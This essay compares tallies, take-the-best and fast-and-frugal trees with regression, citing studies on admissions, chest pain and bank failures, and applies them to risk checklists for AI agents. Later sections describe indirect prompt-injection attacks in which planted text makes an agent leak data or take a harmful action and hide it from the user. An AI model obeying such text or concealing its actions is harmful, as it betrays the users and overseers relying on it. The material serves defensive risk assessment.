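The formula applies to numerical predictions. A checklist produces a yes-or-no decision, so a wrong weight matters only when it puts an agent on the wrong side of the cutoff. The two methods may therefore differ less in practice than in their totals.

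### Dawes and the weights that hardly matter

Researchers had evidence from real decisions well before this explanation appeared in psychology textbooks. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes calls a linear model "improper" if its weights aren't chosen to best fit the data. Someone might choose them by intuition or at random, or make them all equal.

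One of Dawes's examples is the selection of graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Faculty members later rated 111 of the admitted students, and Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three cues: a test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's original ratings, which Dawes could compare with the later ones for only 23 students, had a correlation of .19 with them (zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match). Regression, with weights calculated from half the students and tested on the other half, reached .38. The three cues with equal weights reached .48.

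Dawes also discusses studies in which students at two universities used ten cues to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students at Illinois. In another, 29 clinical psychologists used eleven personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic.

| Prediction | Cases per cue | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
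| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 37 | .19 | .48 | .38 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 9 | .33 and .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 78 | .28 | .34 | .46 |

Equal weights beat the average human judge every time, but regression clearly beat them on the psychiatric patients, where it had by far the most cases per cue. According to Dawes, regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights on new cases. The Oregon regression was near that threshold, since half of 111 students is about 18 per cue.

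By this standard, a company with a three-question checklist would need records on 45 to 60 agents before regression was worth trying. It would probably need many more, because leaks are rare. If only one of 60 agents has leaked data, the company knows almost nothing about what leaking agents have in common.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each problem. On average, these models did at least as well as the human judges in all five comparisons. Dawes attributes this to what decision theorists call a flat maximum, meaning that weights fairly close to the best ones give almost the same results. For example, if one formula counts the first of two uncorrelated cues double and another counts the second double, their results still correlate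 at .80.

Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that these early tests were slightly unfair to regression, because it had to predict new cases and equal weights did not. This matters less than it sounds, because equal weights leave almost nothing to fit if someone sets the direction of each cue beforehand.

Using correlations to judge a checklist is harder to defend. Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation leaves out the harm done by mistakes, such as rejecting a qualified student. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A department with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, and a correlation reflects how well a method ranks them. Similarly, a security team with time for ten full reviews has to choose which agents to review. But a team deciding whether a single agent may run has to choose a cutoff, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the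 cutoff will catch enough dangerous agents.

Experts are still useful for deciding what a rule should consider. In a study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were virtually unrelated to how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors recorded did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. For AI agents, that would support having security experts write the questions and a fixed rule combine the answers.

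### Fitting the past and predicting new cases

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran a fairer contest on 20 data sets, with subjects ranging from fish fertility to house prices. The task was always to pick which of two items ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. As Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016) describe in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, the data sets averaged 67 items, and the 1999 team used half of the data to set up each method and the other half to test it, repeating this thousands of times with different random splits.

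The comparison with tallying and regression included a third method, take-the-best. It checks the cues in order of how often each one points the right way, decides on the first cue that distinguishes the two items, and ignores the rest. It looked up 2.4 cues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7.

According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, regression best fit the data used to set its weights, but both simple rules, take-the-best and tallying, predicted better on average. In Keller and Katsikopoulos's account of the same study, take-the-best and regression each made 76 percent of predictions correctly, and tallying only 69 percent. The two accounts agree that take-the-best predicted at least as well as regression, but disagree about whether tallying did.

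The form of the cues may explain the difference. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the same 20 data sets in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They say that the original simulations split each numerical cue at its median, so a house counted only as large or small. If the 76 percent for regression comes from a version that kept the exact numbers, both accounts could be right. That would also be a warning about checklists, because "can it see private data?" treats access to one calendar the same as access to a million medical records. Recording that difference could help regression, but not a method that only counts yes answers.

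In a later dispute, the result depended on how the methods were tested. Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the task of judging which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods had learned from up to 40 percent of the cities, and did worse when they had learned from more. But Chater's team had tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favours the most flexible method. When Henry Brighton repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

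### Using all the information, but cautiously

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules often beat ordinary regression, but they reject the conclusion that the rules do better because they ignore information. They consider ordinary regression a weak comparison because it relies too heavily on a small sample. A better method would use the whole sample but give it less weight.

Their argument starts from ridge regression, a common technique in machine learning, which chooses the weights that minimise this sum:

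(squared errors on past cases) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the penalty on large weights increases, so the weights shrink towards zero and depend less on accidents of the sample. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. It has the same effect as a Bayesian prior, here a belief held before seeing the data that the weights are probably small, and a larger θ corresponds to a stronger belief.

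Parpart and colleagues add the restriction that the direction of each cue is known, so a danger sign can never get a negative weight. They then prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights approach zero but their ratios approach one. When a rule only compares two items, only the ratios matter, so the method turns into tallying. A related model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, turns into take-the-best. On this account, tallying and ordinary regression are the two ends of a scale, with tallying learning nothing from the data about the size of the weights and regression relying on the data alone.

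The best predictions came from methods between the simple rule and the detailed model, which use a prior of intermediate strength. This held on all 20 data sets, with 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons wherever the data allowed.

The clean-up example shows why. With 12 agents, equal weights add 2 to the unavoidable error of 16, and regression adds 4. Suppose the company sets each weight to two-thirds of the equal weight of 4 plus one-third of the regression estimate. The added error falls to about 1.3, and the total is 17.3, which is better than either method alone. Any mixture that takes less than two-thirds from the regression estimate beats both.

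Parpart and colleagues also found that even regression without any useful prior beat tallying when they supplied the directions of the cues in advance. They explain that in earlier contests, the methods had to learn the directions from the data, and regression lost partly because it sometimes got them wrong. For an agent checklist, the directions can be worked out without data. For example, access to private information clearly makes a leak more likely. Tallying's advantage in the earlier contests is therefore a poor argument for using it on agents. Tallying can still win when all the directions are right, as it does in the clean-up example, but only if the true weights are nearly equal or the sample is very small.

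These results also warrant some caution. The simulations took the directions of the cues from the complete data sets, including the test cases, whereas an expert might get a direction wrong. Parpart and colleagues also split the data by pairs, so the same house could appear in both a training pair and a test pair, which makes the task easier than predicting the price of an unfamiliar house. And they identified the best strength for the prior only by comparing the results. A company would have to choose the strength beforehand, normally by setting aside some of its data, and a company with records on a dozen agents has little data to spare.

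The theoretical claim that more information can only help holds for a correctly specified Bayesian model. If attackers change their methods, last year's data may be misleading in a way that the model's prior does not account for. Gigerenzer's case for simple rules is strongest here, although a simple rule based on last year's attacks could also fail.

The amount of training data affects which method works better. In the reanalysis by Parpart and colleagues, one data set contained 22 houses with ten cues each. Take-the-best was better than ordinary regression at identifying which of two houses had sold for more after 20 training comparisons, but regression was better after 100.

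### A decision tree for chest pain

Keller and Katsikopoulos also describe a test of classification, which is closer to what an agent checklist does. The test compared fast-and-frugal trees with logistic regression (regression for yes-or-no outcomes) and larger decision trees from machine learning on 30 data sets, 11 of them medical. The results again depended heavily on how many cases the methods had to learn from. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, report that when information was scarce, the fast-and-frugal trees predicted as well as logistic regression and one percentage point worse than the machine-learning trees.

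The best-known practical example comes from a rural hospital in Michigan, where doctors were sending about 90 percent of patients with serious chest pain to the coronary care unit. Only 25 percent of those admitted had had a heart attack. Wegwarth and colleagues call this defensive decision making, since patients can sue a doctor for doing too little but not for doing too much. To improve these decisions, researchers introduced the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a pocket card based on logistic regression. A doctor checked for combinations of seven symptoms, found the matching figures among about 50 probabilities, and entered them into a calculator.

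*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) describes a trial in which the hospital gave its junior doctors the card in alternate weeks. Over the year, with 89 patients, having the card made no difference to admissions (the odds ratio was 1.046, where 1 means no effect). But the odds of admission had already fallen by about five-sixths at least six months before the trial began, after a staff conference that explained how the instrument worked. By the time of the trial, the doctors were as accurate as the instrument at its best, whether or not they had the card with them.

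Green and Mehr suggest that the doctors had learned which symptoms to look at and didn't need the probabilities. This would fit Dawes's view that choosing the cues matters more than weighting them. But the evidence is only suggestive. It comes from comparing patients before and after the conference, so something else that changed at the hospital could have contributed to the drop in admissions.

The surprise led Green and Mehr to build a fast-and-frugal tree. If an electrocardiogram shows a particular change in the ST segment, the patient goes to coronary care. If it doesn't, and chest pain is not the main complaint, the patient goes to a regular bed. For everyone else, the decision depends on one more question, about other warning signs. According to Wegwarth and colleagues, the tree sent a larger share of the patients who had heart attacks to coronary care than either the doctors' original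 judgment or the instrument did, with comparatively few false alarms.

The comparison probably favored the tree. The instrument's designers had developed it on several thousand patients in New England, while Green and Mehr designed their tree after studying decisions at the Michigan hospital. Wegwarth and colleagues mention no separate group of patients for testing the tree. The result shows that three questions can describe one hospital's patients very well, but it is weaker evidence that the tree would beat the instrument at another hospital.

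Wegwarth and colleagues also give an example in which the more detailed tool did slightly better. Doctors treating children with pneumonia have to decide whether to prescribe macrolides, a group of antibiotics to which many bacteria have become resistant. The simple rule is to prescribe them only if the child is over three years old and has had a fever for more than two days. Like the lethal trifecta, this is an all-of rule. The more detailed tool, a scoring system based on logistic regression, uses the same two facts but gives different scores for different ages and lengths of fever. It identified 75 percent of the cases in which the relevant bacterium was likely, compared with 72 percent for the simple rule. A three-point difference may be acceptable for a rule that a doctor can memorise, although Wegwarth and colleagues do not give the false alarm rates.

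### Predicting which banks would fail

The most detailed of these comparisons concerns the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, covers 116 large banks from 25 countries. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed and 74 had survived. Few had formally defaulted, so the researchers mostly counted a bank as failed if it had needed several kinds of government rescue.

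They designed a tree with four questions, using figures from the end of 2006:

- Is the bank's own capital less than 4.1 percent of its total assets (its leverage ratio)? If so, it gets a red flag.
- Is its stock-market value less than 16.8 percent of its assets, after adjusting the assets for risk? If so, it gets a red flag.
- Has it borrowed less than $177 billion from other institutions and financial markets? If so, it gets a green flag.
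- Are its loans to ordinary customers more than 1.4 times their deposits? If so, it gets a red flag, and otherwise a green one.

The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a large rescue, had a leverage ratio of 1.7 percent and failed the tree's first question. Its answers to the second and fourth questions would have looked reassuring, and a regression might have let them offset the first, but the tree ignores them. However, the tree passed the American bank Wachovia, whose losses came partly from risky mortgages that none of the four questions covers.

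The tree flagged 82 percent of the banks that failed and 50 percent of those that survived, in the same data the researchers had used to design it. The first question alone, with a nearly identical cutoff, flagged 74 percent of the failures and 35 percent of the survivors. Adding the other three questions therefore raised sensitivity by 8 points and lowered specificity by 15. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a point of sensitivity matters nearly twice as much as a point of specificity. Aikman and colleagues say only that the trees would start to perform better if hits counted for more than false alarms. They add that a rule based on a single number might miss risks building up elsewhere or be easy for banks to game.

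Aikman and colleagues picked 70 percent of the banks at random, used them to build a tree by a fixed procedure and to fit a logistic regression with the same indicators, and tested both on the remaining 30 percent. They did this 1,000 times. Regression did better than the automatically built tree with all four indicators, but the tree tended to do better when the indicator for borrowing was left out. The tree that the researchers had designed by judgment, with updated cutoffs, did slightly better than the automatic ones. Keller and Katsikopoulos write that none of 20 versions of logistic regression outperformed the tree. That matches the results for the tree designed by judgment, but not for the automatic tree with four indicators. Aikman and colleagues describe the two methods as about equal, which is a fair summary.

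The test was less strict than it looks, because the researchers chose the four indicators partly for how well each separated failed banks from survivors in the full set, which included the test banks. This helped both methods and probably makes them look better than they would on unfamiliar banks. All the banks also went through the same crisis, so the random split shows how a rule based on some banks applies to others in 2007, and the next crisis may have different causes. Aikman and colleagues suggest trying regularised regression in future work. This kind of intermediate method did best for Parpart and colleagues, so the bank study leaves open whether the tree could match it.

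Another part of the same paper did test a combination of a simple rule and a detailed model, using simulated loan losses. Banks need enough capital to absorb such losses, and regulators can set the amount with fixed percentages or with a statistical model of how often borrowers default. A model based on the previous five years tended to set capital too low after a calm period, and for most types of loan the fixed percentages protected the simulated bank better. The model needed about 20 years of data to reach its intended level of safety. But when the researchers stopped the estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, the model became as safe as the fixed percentages for all but the riskiest loans, and generally required less capital. For the riskiest loans, the model had fewer shortfalls than the fixed percentages even without this minimum, but it required more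 capital.

### A rule for military checkpoints

In all these studies, the detailed model had past cases to learn from. Keller and Katsikopoulos built a fast-and-frugal tree for a situation where good data may not exist. Soldiers guarding a checkpoint in a military stability operation have to judge whether an approaching vehicle is a threat, and a mistake can kill civilians. Reliable probabilities for such attacks are hard to obtain, so the researchers chose the tree's questions and their order by combining expert knowledge with an analysis of the soldiers' task, rather than calculating them from past incidents.

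People have written most checklists for AI agents without data on past cases. A team without such data cannot fit a regression, so the realistic alternative to a simple rule is unaided judgment. Dawes recommends equal weights for this situation too, and the results from Oregon and Illinois suggest that they would improve on experts' unaided judgment. But in those studies someone eventually recorded how the students did. A team can write a checkpoint tree or an agent checklist without data on outcomes, but it needs that data to find out whether the rule works.

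## In which conditions does counting work, and when is another simple rule better?

Equal weights did better than regression on Oregon's graduate students but worse on the psychiatric patients. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list the features of an environment that affect how well simple rules do, including the number of past cases, how much the cues overlap, how much their weights vary, and whether the outcome depends linearly on the cues. A team can consider most of these before it has any records of leaks.

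### When the exact weights don't matter

The easiest condition to recognise is dominance, where one agent is at least as bad as another on every cue and worse on at least one. Suppose one assistant reads private files, and another reads the same files plus email from strangers. If they have the direction of each cue right, a count, a weighted sum and take-the-best all rank the second assistant as riskier, so nobody has to know how much each cue matters.

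Cumulative dominance covers more cases, but it requires knowing which cues matter more than others. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, explains it with two piles of coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins. The other has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, so neither pile dominates the other. But the first pile's running totals of coins (6, 10, 12) are higher at every step than the second's (3, 8, 9). The first pile must therefore be worth more, and this would hold for any coin values in the same order.

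Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, which make 28 pairs. Dominance settles 19 of them. If the team also knows the order of importance and the risks add up, cumulative dominance settles another eight, although a count ties on six of these. The exact weights matter only for the remaining pair, in which one agent has only the most important property and the other has only the two less important ones.

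In the clean-up example from the previous section, the two smaller weights (4 and 3) add up to more than the largest (5), so a count ranks this last pair correctly. It would rank the pair incorrectly if the weights were 10, 1 and 1.

### When one cue outweighs the rest

Weights are noncompensatory if each one is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 8, 4, 2 and 1. Wang and colleagues report a proof by Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage that take-the-best always makes the same choice as the weighted sum when the cues are yes-or-no and the weights are noncompensatory. The first cue on which two agents differ puts one ahead, and the remaining cues combined weigh too little to change the order.

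Counting does badly when one property outweighs all the others combined. Suppose unsupervised control of payments has a weight of 8 and three minor properties have weights of 4, 2 and 1. An agent that has only control of payments gets a count of one, while an agent with the three minor properties gets a count of three, although its weights add up to only 7.

Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Martignon later used the validity of cues instead of their weights. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives when it distinguishes between two cases. A validity of 0.9 means nine right answers for every wrong one, or odds of 9. If the cues make their errors independently, the most accurate method multiplies the odds of the cues favoring each case and chooses the case with the larger product.

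If all the cues have the same validity, each one multiplies the odds by the same number, so only the count matters and no method can beat tallying. If the odds of each cue exceed the product of the odds of all weaker cues, no method can beat take-the-best. For example, validities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.7 give odds of 9, 3 and 2.33. The product of the two weaker cues' odds is only 7, so the strongest cue should decide even when both others disagree with it. If its validity were 0.8, its odds would be only 4, and the other two should outweigh it. With three cues whose validities are between 0.7 and 0.8, it is therefore best to follow the majority, although tallying still requires a guess when the count is tied.

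### How often the conditions hold

Şimşek looked for these conditions in 51 data sets on subjects ranging from ecology to sport. The table gives the share of pairs that met each condition in the median data set.

| | Cues as exact numbers | Cues as yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| One item dominated the other, or they were equal | 16% | 54% |
| The same for cumulative dominance | 62% | 89% |
| The first distinguishing cue agreed with the weighted sum | 85% | 96% |

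Strictly noncompensatory weights were much less common, appearing on average in only 17 percent of the weighted sums that Şimşek fitted to the yes-or-no data. Even without such weights, the first distinguishing cue usually gave the same answer as the weighted sum, because the weaker cues seldom all pointed the other way.

These figures are encouraging for simple rules in general, but Şimşek took the directions and order of the cues from the weighted sum, so the figures show how well a simple rule can do once someone has found the right order. Turning numbers into yes-or-no answers lowered the average accuracy of the weighted sum from 79 to 74 percent.

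Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, asked which simple rule suits which environment. They calculated how often several rules would pick the better of two options from three cues, then applied the results to tasks from published experiments. Where the cues deserved equal weights, equal weighting would have been right 80 percent of the time, against a maximum of 81 percent. Equal weighting was also the best simple rule where the weights differed moderately, at 77 percent. Where the weights were noncompensatory, take-the-best was the best simple rule, also at 77 percent. The average participant never did as well as the best simple rule.

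In simulated environments, the rules agreed on 70 to 92 percent of choices, so a team that picks the wrong simple rule may not notice for a long time. When cues overlapped more, the rules agreed more often, but equal weighting became less accurate and relying on the single best cue became more accurate. The accuracy of take-the-best changed little.

Which rule predicts best also depends on the number of past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) reran the 1999 contest on 19 of its 20 data sets with very small samples. Tallying predicted best after learning from only two items, and take-the-best using exact numbers predicted best after learning from three to ten. With seven items, take-the-best was right 74 percent of the time, close to the 76 percent it reached after learning from half of each data set.

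They also report that in the original contest, regression limited to yes-or-no cues was right only 68 percent of the time, one percentage point less than tallying. The two accounts in the previous section seemed to conflict because tallying kept up with regression only when regression used these cues instead of the exact numbers.

Accuracy in the small samples depended much more on the directions of the cues than on their order. Directions learned from two items were right about 60 percent of the time, and those learned from ten items about 80 percent. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also asked people to judge the directions without data. In most of the ten data sets they tried, take-the-best did about as well with these guesses as it did after learning from half the items. But intuition can get a direction wrong, as in an experiment they cite where students saw a positive relationship in a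 set of ink-blot results when the real one was negative.

AI agents clearly meet two of the conditions that favour counting. Most teams have few past cases, and it is fairly obvious whether each of the main cues raises or lowers risk. Nobody has shown that the properties on the usual lists have similar validities. Their overlap is also probably not low, because connecting Email-Bot to an inbox gives it both private data and text from strangers.

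### Theft is a chain

The results above mostly treat a weighted sum as the standard a simple rule should match, but some harms from agents don't follow any sum.

Stealing Email-Bot's inbox takes three steps in sequence, and blocking any one of them prevents the theft. OWASP describes a similar attack in which the agent also deletes the attacker's email to hide what happened. If the three steps are independent, the probability of theft is the product of their probabilities. The two agents below are invented examples.

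| | Hostile text arrives | Secrets are reachable | A way out exists | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| Agent Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

An attack on X succeeds 27 times in 1,000, but nobody can steal data from Y in this way, because Y has no way to send data out and so scores zero on the third link. Adding the scores still makes Y look twice as dangerous as X, because Y scores high on the first two links.

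The argument for an all-of rule is that it flags X, which has all three links, and passes Y, which lacks one. A tally with a cutoff of two would flag both. However, the all-of rule catches X only if the assessor answers "yes" to a link with a probability of 0.3. For a chain, the assessor should therefore answer "no" only when a link is closed, not when it just seems unlikely.

For Y to be safer than X, its way out must also have a probability at or near zero. If that probability were 0.05 instead of 0, the product would be 0.0405, which makes Y more dangerous than X. The two agents are equally risky when the probability is one in thirty. If the control meant to close this last link fails more often than that, Y is the riskier agent, even though an assessor might record the link as absent. Human approval may well fail more often, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with a coding agent.

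The difference between a weak link and a missing one matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. With 100 independent attempts on X, an attacker would have about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Y would still be safe if its third link were truly closed.

Dominance still works for chains, because raising the probability of one link without lowering that of another can't make a theft less likely. But when each of two agents has properties the other lacks, the one with more properties isn't necessarily more dangerous.

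### An agent's own mistakes need no attacker

OWASP also describes an agent with high privileges that misreads an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the root directory, which contains everything else on the system. An attacker could cause this, but so could a misunderstanding. An all-of rule with untrusted text as one of its conditions would pass an agent that takes instructions only from its owner, even if that agent could wipe a server.

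For mistakes, the relevant cues are the permissions that an agent could misuse. Suppose the same numbers now describe three permissions, to delete files, send mail and make payments. Each number is the probability that the agent will cause serious damage by misusing that permission within a year. One serious mistake is enough, so the probability of harm is one minus the probability that all three permissions stay harmless:

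- Agent X: 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657
- Agent Y: 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.99

Now the sum ranks the agents correctly and the product does not. Y's third permission is harmless, but the other two can still cause an accident. If the permissions are about equally dangerous, counting them is a reasonable way to rank agents. If any one of them could cause unacceptable damage, a single "yes" should be enough to trigger a review.

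An agent can cause harm through both theft and mistakes, and no single cutoff on one list suits both. A team could use an all-of rule for theft and a separate count of risky permissions for mistakes, and review the agent if either check flags it.

### Overlap among the ten AIVSS factors

A count also goes wrong when two of its cues carry the same information, because it counts one fact twice. The scores in OWASP's ten worked examples for AIVSS offer a rough check for this problem.

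Opacity gets the full point in all ten examples, so it raises every score but doesn't help distinguish the examples. Autonomy gets the full point in nine. Language (whether ordinary language drives the agent's actions) and context (whether the agent acts on signals from its environment) have identical scores in nine of the ten, and their correlation is .93. OWASP defines the two factors differently, but some overlap is expected because a language model usually receives information about its environment as text.

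Merging language and context into one factor, and dividing the sum by nine instead of ten, shows the effect of the double counting.

| OWASP's example | CVSS of the flaw | Language and context | Published score | Score after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 1.0 each | 7.1, High | 6.8, Medium |
| Several agents fail to keep proper logs | 5.3 | 0 each | 8.3, High | 8.6, High |

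The overlap raises the first example's score and lowers the second's. Only the first of the ten examples moves to a different severity band, so double counting would rarely change a decision here. Double counting matters most when the flaw itself is mild, because the factors then make up most of the score.

The evidence is weak because OWASP wrote the examples to illustrate ten kinds of risk, not to represent real agents. In the two examples where language and context are both zero, the problem lies in the software around the agent. An organisation could get better evidence by scoring a few dozen of its own agents and looking for factors that almost always rise and fall together. It could then merge those factors or keep only the best predictor.

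An all-of rule doesn't have this problem in the same form, because asking about the same link twice can't make a broken chain complete. But the repeated question is wasted, and an assessor who thinks the rule has three independent safeguards may be relying on two.

### Setting the cutoff by the cost of errors

Hogarth and Karelaia penalised large errors more than small ones, but they treated errors in both directions alike. That makes sense for choosing between two job candidates, but a checklist's two kinds of error have different consequences. A miss lets a dangerous agent run, while a false alarm sends a harmless one to an unnecessary review.

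If *p* is the probability that an agent will leak data, and a review would prevent the leak, the agent should get a review when

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

If missing a leak is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the review is worthwhile for any agent whose probability of leaking data is more than 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. To choose a cutoff for a tally, a team needs to know how often agents with each count leak data. The next table breaks down the 1,000 agents and 20 leaks at the invented company from the first section.

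| Properties present | Agents | Leaked data | Share that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 386 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 90 | 8 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 33.3% |

At a cost ratio of 50, the company should review agents with two or three properties, since both groups are above the 2 percent threshold. This is the rule from the first section, with 4 misses and 98 false alarms. If a miss were only 5 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 17 percent, and the company should review only agents with all three. At a ratio of 200, it should review any agent with at least one property.

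A cutoff therefore implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately. For this company, an all-of rule is best only if a miss is between 2 and about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Most companies would consider a leak of customer records more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary review.

The argument for an all-of rule still holds when the harm is a pure chain and the answers are accurate. In that case, none of the 90 agents with two properties would have leaked anything, and reviewing them would be pointless at any cost ratio. In the example, eight of them did leak data, perhaps through their own mistakes or because someone wrongly recorded a link as closed. Leaks in that row are a sign that the harm isn't a pure chain or that the answers are unreliable.

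### Exits do the same job in a tree

In a fast-and-frugal tree, the exits replace the cutoff. According to Wang and colleagues, Shenghua Luan, Lael Schooler and Gigerenzer showed in 2011 that choosing the exits is equivalent to setting the decision criterion in signal detection theory, which studies how to separate signals from noise. Their simulations confirmed that early alarm exits work better when misses do more harm than false alarms, and late ones when false alarms do more harm. With suitable exits, the trees also outperformed more elaborate signal detection models, unless those models had about 500 cases to learn from.

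*A Transparent, Simple AI Tool* (Martignon, Engel and Erickson, 2022) shows how to build a tree from records, using Green and Mehr's data on 89 patients, 15 of whom had heart attacks. The first step is to test each question alone and find what share of the patients it flags had a heart attack. The electrocardiogram question had the highest share, at 39 percent, so it goes first. It flags about 33 patients, including 13 of the 15 who had heart attacks. Adding the questions about chest pain and other warning signs flags all 15, but raises the total flagged to about 50.

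The longer tree misses two fewer heart attacks but raises about 15 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing one heart attack is worse than seven or eight unnecessary admissions, which it surely is. Martignon and colleagues built the tree using these same patients, so its perfect sensitivity may not hold for others.

### A three-question tree for agents

Without similar records for agents, a team has to choose the questions and exits by reasoning about how harm occurs. Here is one illustration, which nobody has tested:

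1. Can the agent delete data, spend money or change a live system without a reliable check? If yes, send it to a full review. If no, continue.
2. Can text from outsiders reach the model? If no, approve the agent. If yes, continue.
3. Can private data that the agent can read leave the organisation? If yes, send it to a full review. If no, approve it.

The first question is mainly about the agent's own mistakes. One dangerous permission is enough to cause them, so "yes" leads directly to an alarm. The other two questions are about theft, which requires several conditions to be met together, so "no" to either one leads to a pass. The third question combines two of these conditions, since private data can leave only if the agent can read it and has a way to send it.

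A maintenance agent that can wipe a server but takes instructions only from its owner would pass the lethal trifecta test, but this tree would send it to a review. Email-Bot gets through the first question if it can only read and send mail. Strangers can write to it, so the result depends on the third question. If it sends mail freely, it needs a review. If its owner approves each message, the answer depends on whether the owner reliably stops suspicious ones. The tree would approve a research agent without private data, even though the agent might repeat a fraudulent link from a website, a harm the tree doesn't cover.

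The tree gives the same results as a weighted count in which the first question is worth two points and the others one point each, with a cutoff of two. A dangerous permission alone triggers an alarm, and so do the other two properties together. As with the heart disease tree in the first section, no count with equal weights could give the same results.

Martignon and colleagues cite a theorem that describes every fast-and-frugal tree in a similar way. If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", a team can list the possible sets of answers in dictionary order, from 000 to 111. Every tree then divides this list at a single point. The tree here divides it just before 011, so 011 and every set after it lead to a review.

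A team with different error costs could keep the questions and change the exits. The four possible arrangements are:

| First exit | Second exit | Sets of answers that raise the alarm, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on "yes" | Alarm on "yes" | 7 |
| Alarm on "yes" | Pass on "no" | 5 |
| Pass on "no" | Alarm on "yes" | 3 |
| Pass on "no" | Pass on "no" | 1 |

The rule in the top row raises the alarm if any answer is "yes", and the rule in the bottom row does so only if every answer is "yes". A tally of three questions allows only one setting between these extremes, a cutoff of two, which flags four sets of answers. A tree allows two, but their effect depends on the order of the questions. The rule in the third row would immediately pass an agent without a dangerous permission, even if an attacker could steal data from it, so it would be a poor choice for these questions however much trouble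 false alarms caused.

### Matching the rule to the conditions

| Condition | Suitable rule | Example for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cues have similar validities and little overlap | Tally | Several separate permissions, each about equally easy to misuse |
| There are few past cases, but the directions are clear | Tally, or a tree if the most important cue is also clear | A company's first agents |
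| One cue outweighs all the others together | Tree that starts with this cue | Unsupervised control of payments |
| One agent is at least as bad on every cue | Any rule with the right directions | A new version that gains a permission and loses none |
| Harm requires every link in a chain | All-of rule, with "no" only for links that are really closed | Data theft by prompt injection |
| Any one property can cause unacceptable harm | Alarm on a single "yes" | Permission to delete the only copy of important records |
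| Two cues nearly always occur together | Merge them before counting, or use the better one | Language and context in AIVSS |
| Misses cost much more than false alarms | Lower cutoff, or earlier alarm exits | An agent that handles medical records |
| False alarms cost nearly as much as misses | Higher cutoff, or earlier pass exits | An agent that works on disposable test data |

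## Do the properties on these lists predict harm from AI agents?

Choosing between a tally, a tree and an all-of rule matters only if the cues predict harm. The ideal evidence would resemble the table of 1,000 agents in the first section. A company would record which agents had each property, wait a year, and count the leaks among agents with and without it.

The published evidence is weaker. In an attack test, researchers build an agent that already has the dangerous properties and measure how often attackers succeed. Incident records cover only agents that failed, which is one column of the table. An analyst who saw only the 20 leaks could work out that the checklist flagged 16 of them, but not that it also flagged 98 agents that leaked nothing. Expert surveys measure what specialists believe about risk, which may not match what happens.

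### Exposure to untrusted text

The best-tested property is exposure to untrusted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants attacked 13 models using indirect injections, which arrive in something the agent reads, such as an email, rather than from the person chatting with it. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 had the agent use tools such as a shop's order system, 15 had it work on code, and 8 had it operate a computer through the screen.

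Each scenario gave the attacker one place to write. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid this in its answer to the user. For example, an attacker could make a mail assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

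Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger writing to Email-Bot would know much less. But a busy agent may read thousands of messages a day, so even a low success rate can matter.

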